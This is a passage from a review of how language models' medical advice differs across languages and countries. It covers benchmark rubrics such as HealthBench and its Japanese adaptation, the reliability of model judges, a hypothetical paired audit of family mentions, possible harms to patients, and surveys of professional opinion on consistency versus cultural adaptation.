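Doctors who review answers in only one language would probably miss the difference in the eye-drop example. A Spanish-speaking doctor might find it natural to involve the daughter, and an English-speaking doctor might see nothing missing from the English answer. Somebody has to read both answers or compare the two doctors' notes to find the difference.

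### Persona checklists and model judges

Persona checklists like CCBench's account for the patient's own wishes. In the eye-drop example, the checklist would include whether this woman wants her daughter's help, and a model judge would check whether each answer fits.

The two people who annotated 50 CCBench answers agreed with each other 74% of the time, but with the judge, GPT-5.2, only 64% and 62% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues call the judge's agreement moderate to high, but it may be little better than chance. In the main test, GPT-5.2 judged that its own answers met 28.7% of the recommendations when it had the conversation history. Two judges who each said "yes" at random 28.7% of the time would agree on about 59% of recommendations:

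0.287² + 0.713² ≈ 0.59

This is only a rough guide, because the paper does not say how often the annotators said "yes" in the 50 answers.

Unclear instructions may have made the judge, GPT-5.2, less reliable. It was instructed to lean towards "no" when it could not confirm that an answer accommodated a custom, but towards "yes" when the answer's style suggested that it did. In one example from the prompt, advice to a patient fasting during Ramadan to take a medicine after the evening meal counts as respecting the fast, even though the answer never mentions fasting. This is sensible because the advice would work for the patient, but a model can also meet a recommendation by accident this way.

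GPT-5.2 also graded its own answers, so when grading it may have overlooked the same wishes it overlooked when answering. More human annotators, including people who follow the customs in question, would be the best check.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. Doctors wrote the criteria, and a model judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible points.

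Suppose an invented rubric for chest pain gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for advising against driving and 5 for asking about other symptoms. It takes away 8 points for advising the user to wait until morning. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the mistake would score:

(9 + 6) / (9 + 6 + 5) = 0.75

If the first criterion required another country's emergency number, the same answer would lose 9 points and score 0.30. The judge would still be correct, because it only checks whether the answer meets the criterion as written.

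Rubrics can cover family more directly than general scales can. For the eye-drop question, a criterion could give points for suggesting that someone else put in the drops. Evaluators who applied it to both the Spanish and English answers would find the difference, but they would miss it if nobody had thought to write that criterion.

### An Indian chatbot and an American rubric

Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, argue that HealthBench penalises good answers for users in India. They tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health from a women's health charity in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 single questions from HealthBench. The judge gave these answers low scores, although local health professionals had rated several of them highly. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers, then read the English answers to find out why.

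One user asked whether she could breastfeed in public and what the laws were. Myna Bolo replied that India has no specific law against it, that people generally accept it and that she could use a shawl for privacy. Under the rubric, the answer should have mentioned that the United States protects breastfeeding in public, although this is irrelevant to a mother in Mumbai.

However, the question didn't mention a country. An answer about India alone would be just as unhelpful to a mother in Chicago, so the criterion makes some sense for a chatbot with users everywhere. Myna Bolo's designers knew where its users lived, but the rubric could not account for this.

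Costs caused a similar problem. Myna Bolo's answer to a user was that government hospitals in India fit contraceptive coils for free, but the criterion covered insurance and prices that could reach $1,300 or more. A rubric that rewarded the American price would reward information that is wrong for this user.

The example about fish is less convincing. When a user asked which fish were safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu, katla and pomfret. Dey and colleagues object that the rubric required a list of fish from the American market. But the criterion in their appendix is to name fish to avoid because of mercury, including shark, marlin and swordfish. People eat shark in India too, so the answer would have been better with a warning about particular fish, though the list may need different species for India.

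Dey and colleagues use seven examples to show that a rubric can penalise locally sound advice, but they don't count how many of the 244 low scores had a similar cause. One of the seven is not really about culture. A user wrote "heavy bleed 48", which the chatbot interpreted as 48 hours, while the rubric was based on 48 being an age.

### Adapting the criteria to Japan

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 5,000 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to estimate how much of the benchmark would fit Japan. It labelled 82.1% of the conversations but only 39.1% of the rubrics as directly applicable. The other rubrics needed changes or did not suit Japan at all, for example because they called for an American or Russian crisis line.

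The paper describes the 39.1% as a share of individual criteria, based on labels from Gemini that no doctor checked. But the labels add up to exactly 5,000, so Gemini seems to have given one label to each whole rubric. A rubric with a dozen universal criteria and one American phone number would then count as needing changes, which would make the mismatch look larger than it is.

In one case, GPT-4.1 advised a Japanese-speaking user with newly diagnosed diabetes to eat protein such as fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The answer failed a criterion that named tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Hisada and colleagues blame the Western foods in the rubric, but the criterion also required advice to eat more protein to feel full. The judge did not find that advice in the answer, so the answer might have failed even with Japanese foods in the rubric.

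In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (November 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations with patients and other lay users, going through the criteria one by one. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes. A doctor then accepted, rewrote or rejected each draft, two other doctors reviewed the result, and the research team settled the remaining disagreements.

Changes to the 1,030 translated criteria:

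| Change | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Adapted to Japan | 335 |
| Wording only | 231 |
| General improvement or corrected mistake | 58 |
| Reworded for a mixed or unclear reason | 148 |
| Deleted | 18 |

The doctors also added 10 criteria, bringing the total to 1,022, and changed the point values of 14 criteria. Two models classified the reasons for the rewording, so the boundaries between the categories are approximate.

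About a third of the final criteria (335) clearly needed adapting to Japan, compared with 61% of rubrics in the 2025 analysis. The samples differ, since the later study included only conversations with lay users and deliberately mixed those likely to need many changes with those likely to need few. Still, the gap suggests that labelling whole rubrics exaggerated the problem.

Most of the examples of adaptation concern parts of the health system, such as drugs, guidelines, insurance and emergency numbers. GPT-5.5's instructions also allowed it to change examples about food, work and family, but the main results include no separate count of these changes. So the project is better evidence of whether advice fits Japanese healthcare than of whether it fits Japanese family life.

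### Did the changes affect the scores?

In 44 of the 79 cases, the conversation was the same in the translated and adapted versions, so Hisada and colleagues could grade identical answers with both rubrics. The judge's verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, and for 25.5% of those that GPT-5.5 had drafted specifically for Japan. But verdicts also changed for 7.3% of the criteria whose text and points had stayed the same. Evaluators should allow for this inconsistency in the judge before they attribute a small difference to culture.

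The clearest example is a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated rubric gave 9 points for mentioning Brazilian emergency numbers, which none of the 54 answers from 18 models did. The adapted rubric instead used Japan's ambulance number (119), and 48 of the 54 answers met that criterion. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

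Average scores changed much less, from 0.424 to 0.451, and the models stayed in roughly the same order. The translated version would therefore be good enough for choosing the best model, but a poor guide to whether a model gives Japanese patients the right advice in an emergency.

Some of the changes only corrected errors in HealthBench. More than a third of the problems that the doctors fixed during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions, and another both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine. A higher score on the adapted version therefore does not always mean better cultural fit.

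The judge used by Hisada and colleagues, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, seems to have been more reliable than the one in CCBench. They compared its verdicts with ones that doctors had agreed on together, and it scored 0.85 on balanced F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual doctors scored 0.76 against each other, but comparing the two scores favours the model, because jointly agreed verdicts are more consistent than those of a single doctor.

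It is also easier to judge whether an answer gives the number 119 than whether it respects a patient's wish to defer to her elders. Evaluators who want reliable scores for family content should therefore use concrete criteria, such as whether the answer suggests that someone accompany the patient home.

Local doctors can also write new rubrics instead of adapting foreign ones. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had doctors in China prepare 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Rubrics written this way don't include foreign phone numbers and prices, but the work took 141 doctors, and the results are hard to compare with those from other countries.

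ClinConsensus also shows that good answers can miss many criteria. Zheng and colleagues asked doctors to answer 285 of the cases, and other doctors found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 out of 30. An English answer that leaves out family support could therefore lose points on a rubric that includes it, even if many doctors would have left it out too.

### Which criteria should apply everywhere?

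Some criteria should apply in every country, even if a local answer fails them. Bui and colleagues point out that how a drug works does not vary with culture, while guidance such as when to screen for a disease can differ between countries. They found no medical benchmark that separates these two kinds of question.

Dey and colleagues' examples show how hard the separation can be. In one, a woman who gave birth two weeks ago feels depressed, cries every day and sleeps badly. She asks for medicine or a home remedy. Myna Bolo replies that the feeling is normal and suggests talking to a relative or friend, drinking warm turmeric milk and meditating. It recommends seeing a doctor or therapist if the feeling doesn't go away.

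The criterion called for examples of prescription drugs, such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot should not suggest a prescription without a consultation. But postnatal depression can be dangerous in any country, so a better rubric would still require the answer to recommend prompt medical help and ask about thoughts of self-harm. The suggestion to talk to a relative is good, but it cannot replace either of these.

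In another example, a user's period is almost two weeks late. Myna Bolo mentions stress, weight, diet and exercise before saying she could take a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The criterion required a clear recommendation to take a test if she is sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the vaguer wording on the grounds that sex before marriage is taboo in much of India. The tact is sensible, but a user who has had little sex education may not know what "a chance" means. An evaluator could accept any respectful wording and still require the answer to make clear when she needs a test.

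*JHealthBench-L* suggests that a large share of criteria can apply in more than one country. Of its 1,022 criteria, 471 (46%) needed no change or only new wording. Others, such as the criterion about calling an ambulance, needed a new detail but kept the same purpose.

Dey and colleagues propose keeping HealthBench and adding criteria that describe what a good answer does, with the details depending on region and date. The criterion "gives the emergency number for the user's country" would work in both Brazil and Japan. For eye drops, "suggests a helper if the patient cannot put them in herself" could apply in every language, unlike "advises the patient to make the decision with her family".

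### A hypothetical audit of family content

The most direct way to find a difference between two languages is to ask a model the same questions in both and count how often its answers mention family. The following audit is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

Researchers write 60 questions about recovery from surgery, each in Spanish and English, and bilingual clinicians check that the two versions mean the same thing. The researchers then ask a model each question once in each language. Two bilingual readers mark whether each answer mentions family.

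| | English mentions family | English does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish mentions family | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Spanish does not | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 16 | 44 | 60 |

The model mentions family in 34 of 60 Spanish answers (57%) and 16 of 60 English ones (27%), a difference of 30 percentage points.

Because the questions come in pairs, the right test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs where the two answers differ. The 12 pairs that mention family in both languages and the 22 that mention it in neither do not favour either language. If language made no difference, the other 26 should split about evenly, with 13 in each direction. Instead they split 22 to 4:

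(22 − 4)² / (22 + 4) = 18² / 26 ≈ 12.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If language had no effect, a value of 12.5 or more would occur less than once in a thousand audits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 to 45 percentage points, so the audit gives good evidence of a difference but only a rough estimate of its size.

The researchers should still repeat each question, because a model may mention family in one run and leave it out in the next. Random variation alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 22 to 4, but the researchers can't tell from a single run which of the 22 questions consistently get different answers. If they ask a question ten times in each language and family comes up in nine Spanish answers and one English answer, the difference is stable. If it comes up in six and five, any difference between the first two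 answers may have been chance.

With ten runs of 60 questions, the researchers should first calculate how often each question produces a mention in each language, then compare the 60 pairs of rates. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the runs should not count as 600 independent pairs.

The count also can't show which language has the better answers, since a mention of family may be useful or irrelevant. Clinicians should therefore read the questions before they see any answers, and mark those where help from another person matters medically. Suppose they mark 32 of the 60:

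| Answers that mention family | Help is relevant | Help is not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Spanish only | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| English only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither language | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 60 |

When help is relevant, the model leaves out family in 19 of 32 English answers and 8 of 32 Spanish ones. When help is not relevant, the model mentions family in 3 of 28 English answers and 10 of 28 Spanish ones. Making the English answers more like the Spanish ones would therefore correct some omissions but add some unnecessary mentions. For five questions where help is relevant, neither answer mentions family, which would count as agreement if evaluators compared only the two languages.

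The readers should also count advice to get practical help separately from advice to share a decision, because clinicians can judge whether a patient needs help but not whether she wants her family to take part in the decision.

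## What harm could inconsistent advice do, and to whom?

The harm with the most evidence is that a patient who needs help at home never learns to arrange it. There is good evidence that people get different advice depending on the language they write in, but little evidence that anyone recovers worse as a result. There is less evidence of harm from plans that depend on absent relatives, and the least for advice that exposes patients to relatives they are avoiding. All three harms are partly inferred, because researchers have measured the steps between an answer and an outcome only separately.

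### Who asks chatbots about health?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 15% said they used them to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. According to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, use has grown most among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over, the age group that has most cataract operations.

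These surveys provide little information about people who ask in other languages. KFF found that Hispanic adults used AI for health more than White adults did, but it interviewed only 73 of its 2,480 respondents in Spanish. Neither KFF nor Pew reports which language people used with the chatbot. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 403 adults in Saudi Arabia in 2026, but included only people who already used AI for health. About 49% of them did so more than five times a month.

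Some people ask on behalf of a relative. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, about 45% of them in English. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. The results do not compare languages.

Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, watched 27 people in the United States look up health questions. One wanted to know whether the medicines prescribed for a 90-year-old grandmother after eye surgery were all safe. An answer that left out help at home would probably do the grandmother little harm, because somebody was already looking after her. Patients who type the question themselves and have nobody to read the answer with are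 most at risk.

### A patient who never hears that she needs help

Suppose a widow who lives alone asks in English how to look after her eye after cataract surgery. The answer correctly lists the drops, the warning signs and the follow-up appointment, but it does not suggest that someone else put in the drops. She puts them in herself, missing the eye on some days and touching her lashes with the bottle on others, and the eye becomes inflamed or infected.

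Inconsistent advice could harm patients who need help with their treatment. The evidence is strongest that such help matters, since patients often misuse eye drops and carers may help prevent readmissions. GPT-4 also left family support out of its English reasoning. Whether such an omission would harm patients is guesswork, because nobody knows how many would arrange help if a chatbot told them to.

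The number of patients affected also depends on who else advises them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients ask a model about recovery in English, 250 of them live alone, and the model leaves out help at home in 60% of its answers. If hospital staff have already told 90% of these patients to find a helper, 15 have heard it from nobody:

1,000 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 15

If the staff have told only 60% of them, the number rises to 60. A surgical patient has a hospital team to ask, but someone nursing an injury at home may not. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 18% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular healthcare provider.

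Omissions could also harm patients who write in Spanish, if the answers they receive include less about clinical follow-up, such as which symptoms are an emergency. Missing that information is more dangerous than missing a suggestion that a neighbour could help with the drops. These patients may also have understood less of what the hospital told them. Garcia-Lopez and colleagues describe gaps in understanding at discharge among patients who prefer a language other than English, and link these gaps to readmissions and poorly controlled pain.

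### Different plans for the same operation

A brother and sister may both ask a language model about their father's knee replacement, he in English and she in Spanish. His answer recommends booking a physiotherapist, while hers recommends that the family take turns staying with their father. Either plan could be sensible alone, but their father may end up with both or neither.

The tests on hip disease and braces showed that answers can differ in practical detail between languages, but there is less evidence on what bilingual people do with those answers. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied multilingual students talking to a chatbot and found that they switched languages occasionally but mostly used English. The chatbot opened in English, which may have encouraged them to use it, and the study was not about health. If bilingual patients behave the same way, many will get the advice the model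 gives in English, whatever language they speak at home.

About a third of the people Wardle and colleagues observed in 2024 were multilingual, and they raised problems with cultural relevance, voice recognition and where the information came from. The researchers did not compare answers to the same question in two languages.

Sometimes a patient's relative chooses the language used to ask a model for advice. Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Beyond Language*, interviewed 14 patient navigators who help Spanish-speaking patients with limited English use the American health system. One navigator said that in families who have lived in the country for years, teenage or adult children often handle the technology. A father in such a family may receive English advice through his daughter and be unable to check what she left out.

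Garcia-Lopez and colleagues report that patients who prefer a language other than English have more pain, worse function and a higher risk of blood clots and pneumonia after joint replacement. They also report that children whose families prefer another language stay in hospital longer after orthopaedic treatment, and that tasks such as training their carers, obtaining equipment and arranging transport take longer. Advice about help at home might be especially useful to these patients and families.

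But chatbots did not cause these differences, which also reflect income, insurance and access to interpreters. The wider evidence on surgery is mixed. Chatbots might even narrow the gap by giving patients good information in their own language. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* (Cheng, Anampa and colleagues, 2025) rated the overall quality of six chatbots' answers as good.

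### A plan that depends on absent relatives

A man recovering from eye surgery asks for advice in Spanish. The advice is to have his children put in the drops and drive him to the check-up, but they live abroad. He may put the drops in badly on his own or miss the appointment. He may also never ask about a visiting nurse, because the advice made one seem unnecessary.

The navigators' accounts show that a family can be closely involved in a patient's care but too far away to help in person. One navigator works with students from Guatemala who avoid American doctors and consult their mothers and grandmothers back home, who send them medicine. A model that assumed these students had supportive families would be right, but those relatives could not drive them home from hospital. The model could not tell this from the language of the question, which may not be the patient's first language. Some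 speakers of Guatemala's Mayan languages choose Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to find.

Clinics already assume that family can help when they ask patients to bring a relative to interpret. In the Californian study that Garcia-Lopez and colleagues describe, only four of the 35 orthopaedic offices offered Spanish-speaking callers a professional interpreter. Many patients have no relative who knows the medical vocabulary or can take time off work. In a separate study from Colorado, patients whose relatives interpreted were less satisfied with their care than patients whose clinician spoke their language, while patients who used telephone interpreters were about as satisfied as the latter group. This is evidence that relying on relatives can make care worse, but it concerns interpreting in clinics and does not show how often a chatbot's plan fails because nobody is at home to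 help.

A false assumption is at least easy to notice. The man knows where his children live, and he can tell the chatbot that he is alone and ask for another plan. Some patients would find it hard to correct the chatbot. The navigators described clients who cannot read well in either language, or whose phones are so slow that they give up.

### Advice that reaches the wrong relative

Advice to share information or decisions with relatives carries a different risk from advice to get practical help from them. Suppose a woman is hiding a diagnosis from a controlling husband. She asks a chatbot in Spanish about her treatment, and it advises her to discuss the options with him and bring him to the next appointment. If she follows the advice, he will learn about the diagnosis and may interfere with her treatment or punish her.

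Inconsistent advice could do severe harm, but there is only weak evidence that it does. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of American adults use chatbots for health information they feel uncomfortable talking about, which is about half of those who use chatbots for health. The survey does not show whether these people were avoiding their relatives, their doctors or both.

Huang and colleagues say designers should consider the risks of shared devices and accidental disclosure to relatives. Their interviews used storyboards of imagined situations, so they recorded navigators' expectations rather than patients' behavior. Many of the navigators' own examples were about a different fear, that personal information would reach the immigration authorities.

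A husband who reads his wife's phone can also find her conversation with a chatbot, regardless of its language or what the chatbot advised. Inconsistent advice adds to the danger only if it persuades her to tell him something. Most people in her position would probably ignore such advice, since they know their husbands better than a chatbot does. Someone who is unsure what to do, such as a teenager with a sexually transmitted infection, may be easier to persuade. One navigator described patients who treat the doctor and the interpreter as authorities and nod along without understanding, but it is unclear whether they would also defer to a chatbot.

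### Are these harms minor beside medical error?

In a single answer, a wrong dose or a missed emergency is usually far more dangerous than a missing sentence about relatives. But serious errors have become rare in some tests of leading models, such as the hip study, where the raters found no unsafe answers. The two problems also overlap, because irrelevant cultural details can lead a model to the wrong diagnosis.

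*LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* (Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2026) examines information for carers in Saudi Arabia and shows where some errors remain. The researchers put 24 questions to three models in April and May 2025, writing in English as the parents of a child who might have autism. Three specialists scored the answers.

| Model | Accuracy (1 to 3) | Actionability (%) |
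|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.96 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 65.8 |

The inaccurate answers were mostly about how common autism is in Saudi Arabia, genetic risk and the cost of treatment. Akhund and colleagues also warn carers about answers on local services, although services are not one of the three subjects in their detailed results. They attribute the errors to training data that favour Western settings, which is plausible for costs but less obviously so for genetic risk.

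Akhund and colleagues describe the failures as systematic across all three models, but that overstates the problem for Gemini. Its average score corresponds to 23 perfect answers and one that lost a single point, so it cannot have failed on all three subjects. GPT-4o's scores imply four imperfect answers. The question about prevalence is also hard to mark, because Akhund and colleagues consider the usual Saudi estimate, about one child in 180, too low. They turned off web search where they could, which removed an obvious source of local prices.

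A wrong price could lead parents to give up on a therapy they could afford, or to start one they would have to abandon. The study did not observe this, because no carers took part. It also tested only English, so it cannot show whether parents who ask in Arabic get better or worse answers.

The actionability scores are more relevant to the objection. Answers that were nearly perfect for accuracy still fell well short of the 80% standard for telling parents what to do. A low score doesn't prove harm, since answers earn points for features such as checklists, but it does show that an accurate answer can leave out what a family needs.

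Users may find such gaps harder to notice than errors. About half of the participants observed by Wardle and colleagues mentioned trusting information more when it matched something they already knew. This is a reasonable way to catch a wrong dose, but it can miss an omission. The widow could check every sentence of her answer against the hospital's leaflet and find nothing false. She would notice the omission only if the leaflet mentioned a helper and she thought to look for what the chatbot had left out. In the Pew survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but this doesn't show that the answers were complete, because people can't mark an answer down for advice they don't know is missing.

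Many participants in the study by Wardle and colleagues used several sources, which gives them more chances to find the missing advice. Some patients have fewer chances: the navigators worried that their clients could not check what an AI system told them, and one had seen patients stop their blood pressure medicine after friends said it caused dizziness. Bilingual users can also check by asking the same question in their other language and comparing the answers. But if they switch languages as seldom as the students in *Beyond Bilingual* did, few will discover a difference this way.

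## Should a model give the same medical advice in every language?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's medical advice should vary with the language of the question. Some treat a difference as an error because the medical evidence is the same everywhere, while others expect differences because guidelines, health services and ideas about illness vary. Both sides have good arguments, but many medically important differences are between countries, and a model cannot reliably infer a user's country from their language.

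### The case for consistency

A drug works the same way in whatever language a patient asks about it, and doctors around the world draw on the same published research. Many multilingual tests of medical knowledge are based on this assumption. A literature review by Bui and colleagues describes two tests that extend a Spanish medical licensing exam to other languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones. Developers usually translate because few medical questions exist in most languages. Jin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that answers were worse in other languages than in English, gave a moral reason, arguing that everyone should have access to equally good health information.

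Giving the same advice in every language also protects users from a model's guesses about their culture. A bilingual woman with diabetes has the same disease whichever language she asks in. If the model recommends one treatment in Spanish and another in English, one of them is probably worse for her, and she may not know which.

People who accept differences between languages as cultural adaptation may also overlook worse care. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course takes six months, and stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs.

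Two Hausa speakers scored each answer from −1 (harmful) to 2 (correct). Five models small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Some of the low scores came from missing or unreadable answers, which are clearly not cultural adaptation, and others came from answers that were fluent but wrong.

A larger Gemini model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, so Gabriel and colleagues attribute the low Hausa scores to the small models rather than the language. But their averages for each disease are consistent only if the Gemini model answered four questions in each language, all about tuberculosis. On those questions, the small models' average would be 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa. The contrast between the models is still large, but it doesn't show how the Gemini model would handle malaria in Hausa.

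Gabriel and colleagues scored the answers in both languages against Nigeria's national guidelines. Their use of one country's standard for both languages shows that advice can be consistent across languages without being the same in every country.

A model can also give the same wrong answer in different languages. *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an open model could tell routine questions about women's health from those that needed a doctor. After further training in English, French and Arabic, the model labelled as routine 99.4% of the French and Arabic cases that needed a doctor. It looked consistent because it gave nearly every case the same label.

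The researchers had made the training labels by searching for English keywords, even in the French and Arabic texts, so most of those texts were labeled routine. When they took the labels from the English originals instead, the error rate fell to 57.2% in French and 55.8% in Arabic. They could not have found the problem just by comparing answers across languages, because they also needed to know which answers were right.

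### The case for adaptation

Some health questions have no answer that is right everywhere. The price of a contraceptive coil and the number for an ambulance depend on the country, as the disputes over HealthBench showed. Ideas about illness differ too. Bui and colleagues cite the developers of a Chinese benchmark, who argue that a single medical standard ignores traditional Chinese medicine. A model that gives everybody the same answer often bases it on American norms.

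Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured this tendency in Google's Gemini models. They wrote 731 pairs of cases on points where the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, give different advice. Across seven models, answers followed the relevant edition more often in the American cases, by 11.1 percentage points, even though the prompt stated the region. In the international cases, models sometimes mentioned the NHS or Britain's emergency number, 999, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the answers, including its own. It used the same method for both regions, so its double role probably doesn't explain the gap.

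Osteoporosis, which makes bones easy to break, shows how guidelines can differ even when doctors agree about the disease. *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Cortet, Guañabens and colleagues, 2024) compares France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. All five countries define osteoporosis the same way but choose patients for treatment differently. British doctors usually start with FRAX, a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of fracture. French and Spanish doctors rely more on bone scans and previous fractures, while Germany and Italy have their own calculators.

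The German bone-health association DVO (2024) estimates fracture risk over three years instead of ten. It advises doctors to consider medication at a risk of 3% or more if the patient has strong risk factors, and to recommend it at 5% or more. At 10% or more, it recommends a drug that builds new bone.

For example, a woman of 70 with very low bone density at the hip (a T-score of −3.0) is above the 5% threshold. To reach 10%, her risk would have to be 1.6 times as high. More than one fall in the past year multiplies her estimated risk by 2.0, so she would qualify for the bone-building drug if she had fallen twice. FRAX does not include falls, so a doctor who used only FRAX could miss this part of her risk.

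Treatment thresholds also differ between countries. According to *Prevalence of Low Bone Density and Fracture Risk*, American guidance recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 20% for a major fracture or 3% for a hip fracture. The same paper cites a study that put the equivalent German thresholds for women at 10% and 2.6%. A woman with risks of 15% and 2.8% would qualify for treatment in Germany, but in the United States she would need another reason, such as a previous hip fracture.

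### Country or language?

The osteoporosis guidelines are a good reason to adapt advice to the user's country, but not to the language of the question. Bui and colleagues attribute the German method to German-speaking countries. But in its guideline, *Osteoporosis* (2024), the Austrian Society for Bone and Mineral Research tells doctors to use an Austrian version of FRAX. A model that applied the German rules to every question in German would give Austrians advice meant for Germany.

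*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025), a test of advice on bowel cancer screening, also suggests that country matters more than language. Its 54 cases cover who should have screening and when patients should return for another test. In April 2025, surgeons and researchers in four countries put the cases to ChatGPT-4.5 in English, and those in Italy and Romania also used the local language.

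Fully correct answers (out of 54):

| Country | In English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 34 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | n/a |
| Canada | 27 | n/a |
| Romania | 22 | 22 |

Switching to Italian improved the rating of one answer, and switching to Romanian changed none. Language therefore had almost no effect on the ratings, although Zeng and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's performance varied by country and language. The differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because Italy and Romania had no national guidelines that covered every case, so two surgeons from each country decided what counted as correct. The other 32 Romanian answers were all rated partly correct, perhaps because the surgeons there were reluctant to call anything wrong without a guideline.

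Some of the errors could affect care. ChatGPT advised yearly screening for a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed, but the guideline called for a check after three years. A patient who followed this advice could have several unnecessary colonoscopies.

Even when a model knows the user's country, the local guideline may not give her the best medical advice. Cortet and colleagues attribute many of the differences in osteoporosis care to what each country's insurers or health service will pay for. They want European guidelines to be more alike, partly because about 71% of European women who qualify for treatment do not receive it. Doctors within a country can also disagree. In Germany, the society of family doctors formally dissented from DVO's advice on bone-building drugs and wanted a weaker recommendation.

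A patient might therefore want to know both what her own health service offers and that doctors elsewhere would treat her differently. A model can include both in one answer, in any language.

### What do professionals prefer?

Bui and colleagues (September 2026) asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States which position they supported. Of these, 170 were in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (NLP, the field that develops language software) and 57 in anthropology. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

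Participants chose between two opinions or wrote their own. The first was that the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, whatever the language of the question. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should reflect medical practice in that culture.

Among the medical respondents, 57% in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany chose adaptation. The difference between the American and German groups was statistically significant. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation, compared with an average of about 39% of NLP respondents.

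Of the six medical and NLP groups, only the German medical group differed significantly from an even split. The other five were not necessarily evenly divided, because some groups were too small for a moderate preference to reach significance. In the Spanish NLP group, for example, at least 16 of the 21 members would have had to agree for the result to be significant.

Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors think more about cultural differences. They point out that the United States also has the largest share of medical publications about culture, followed by Spain and then Germany. With only three countries, the matching order could easily be a coincidence. The groups also differed in other ways, and some of the medical respondents had not yet finished their studies.

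The wording of the question makes the results hard to apply. A doctor who thinks advice should depend on the patient's country, rather than the language she writes in, would agree with only part of each opinion. The question's examples were also limited to diagnosis, treatment and the interpretation of findings, so someone who wanted the same diagnosis everywhere might still want different advice about help at home.

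The optional comments show some of what the two choices left out. Sixty people wrote one, and 44 of the comments were relevant:

| Main point of the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Keep the medical content and adapt the communication | 13 |
| Illness depends on its cultural setting | 8 |
| Language is not the same as culture | 8 |
| Adaptation risks harmful bias | 7 |
| Translation or terminology could cause errors | 5 |
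| The two choices are too limited | 3 |

The most common suggestion was a compromise between the two positions, but only 13 of the 348 participants proposed it. People who leave comments may also be more dissatisfied with the choices than those who don't.

Bui and colleagues conclude that neither position is clearly preferable. This is a fair summary of professional opinion, but a survey cannot show which approach helps patients more. Nobody took part as a patient, and Bui and colleagues found no study comparing how well patients did with consistent and adapted answers.

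### Can models predict these opinions?

Bui and colleagues also tested whether models could stand in for the professionals. They told 11 open models to answer the survey as someone from one of the three professions and one of the three countries. They asked in English, German and Spanish, with 20 runs for each combination.

Share choosing consistency (%), averaged across countries:

| Profession | People | Models playing the role |
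|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53.7 | 83.6 |
| NLP | 61.2 | 80.0 |
| Anthropology | 19.2 | 16.2 |

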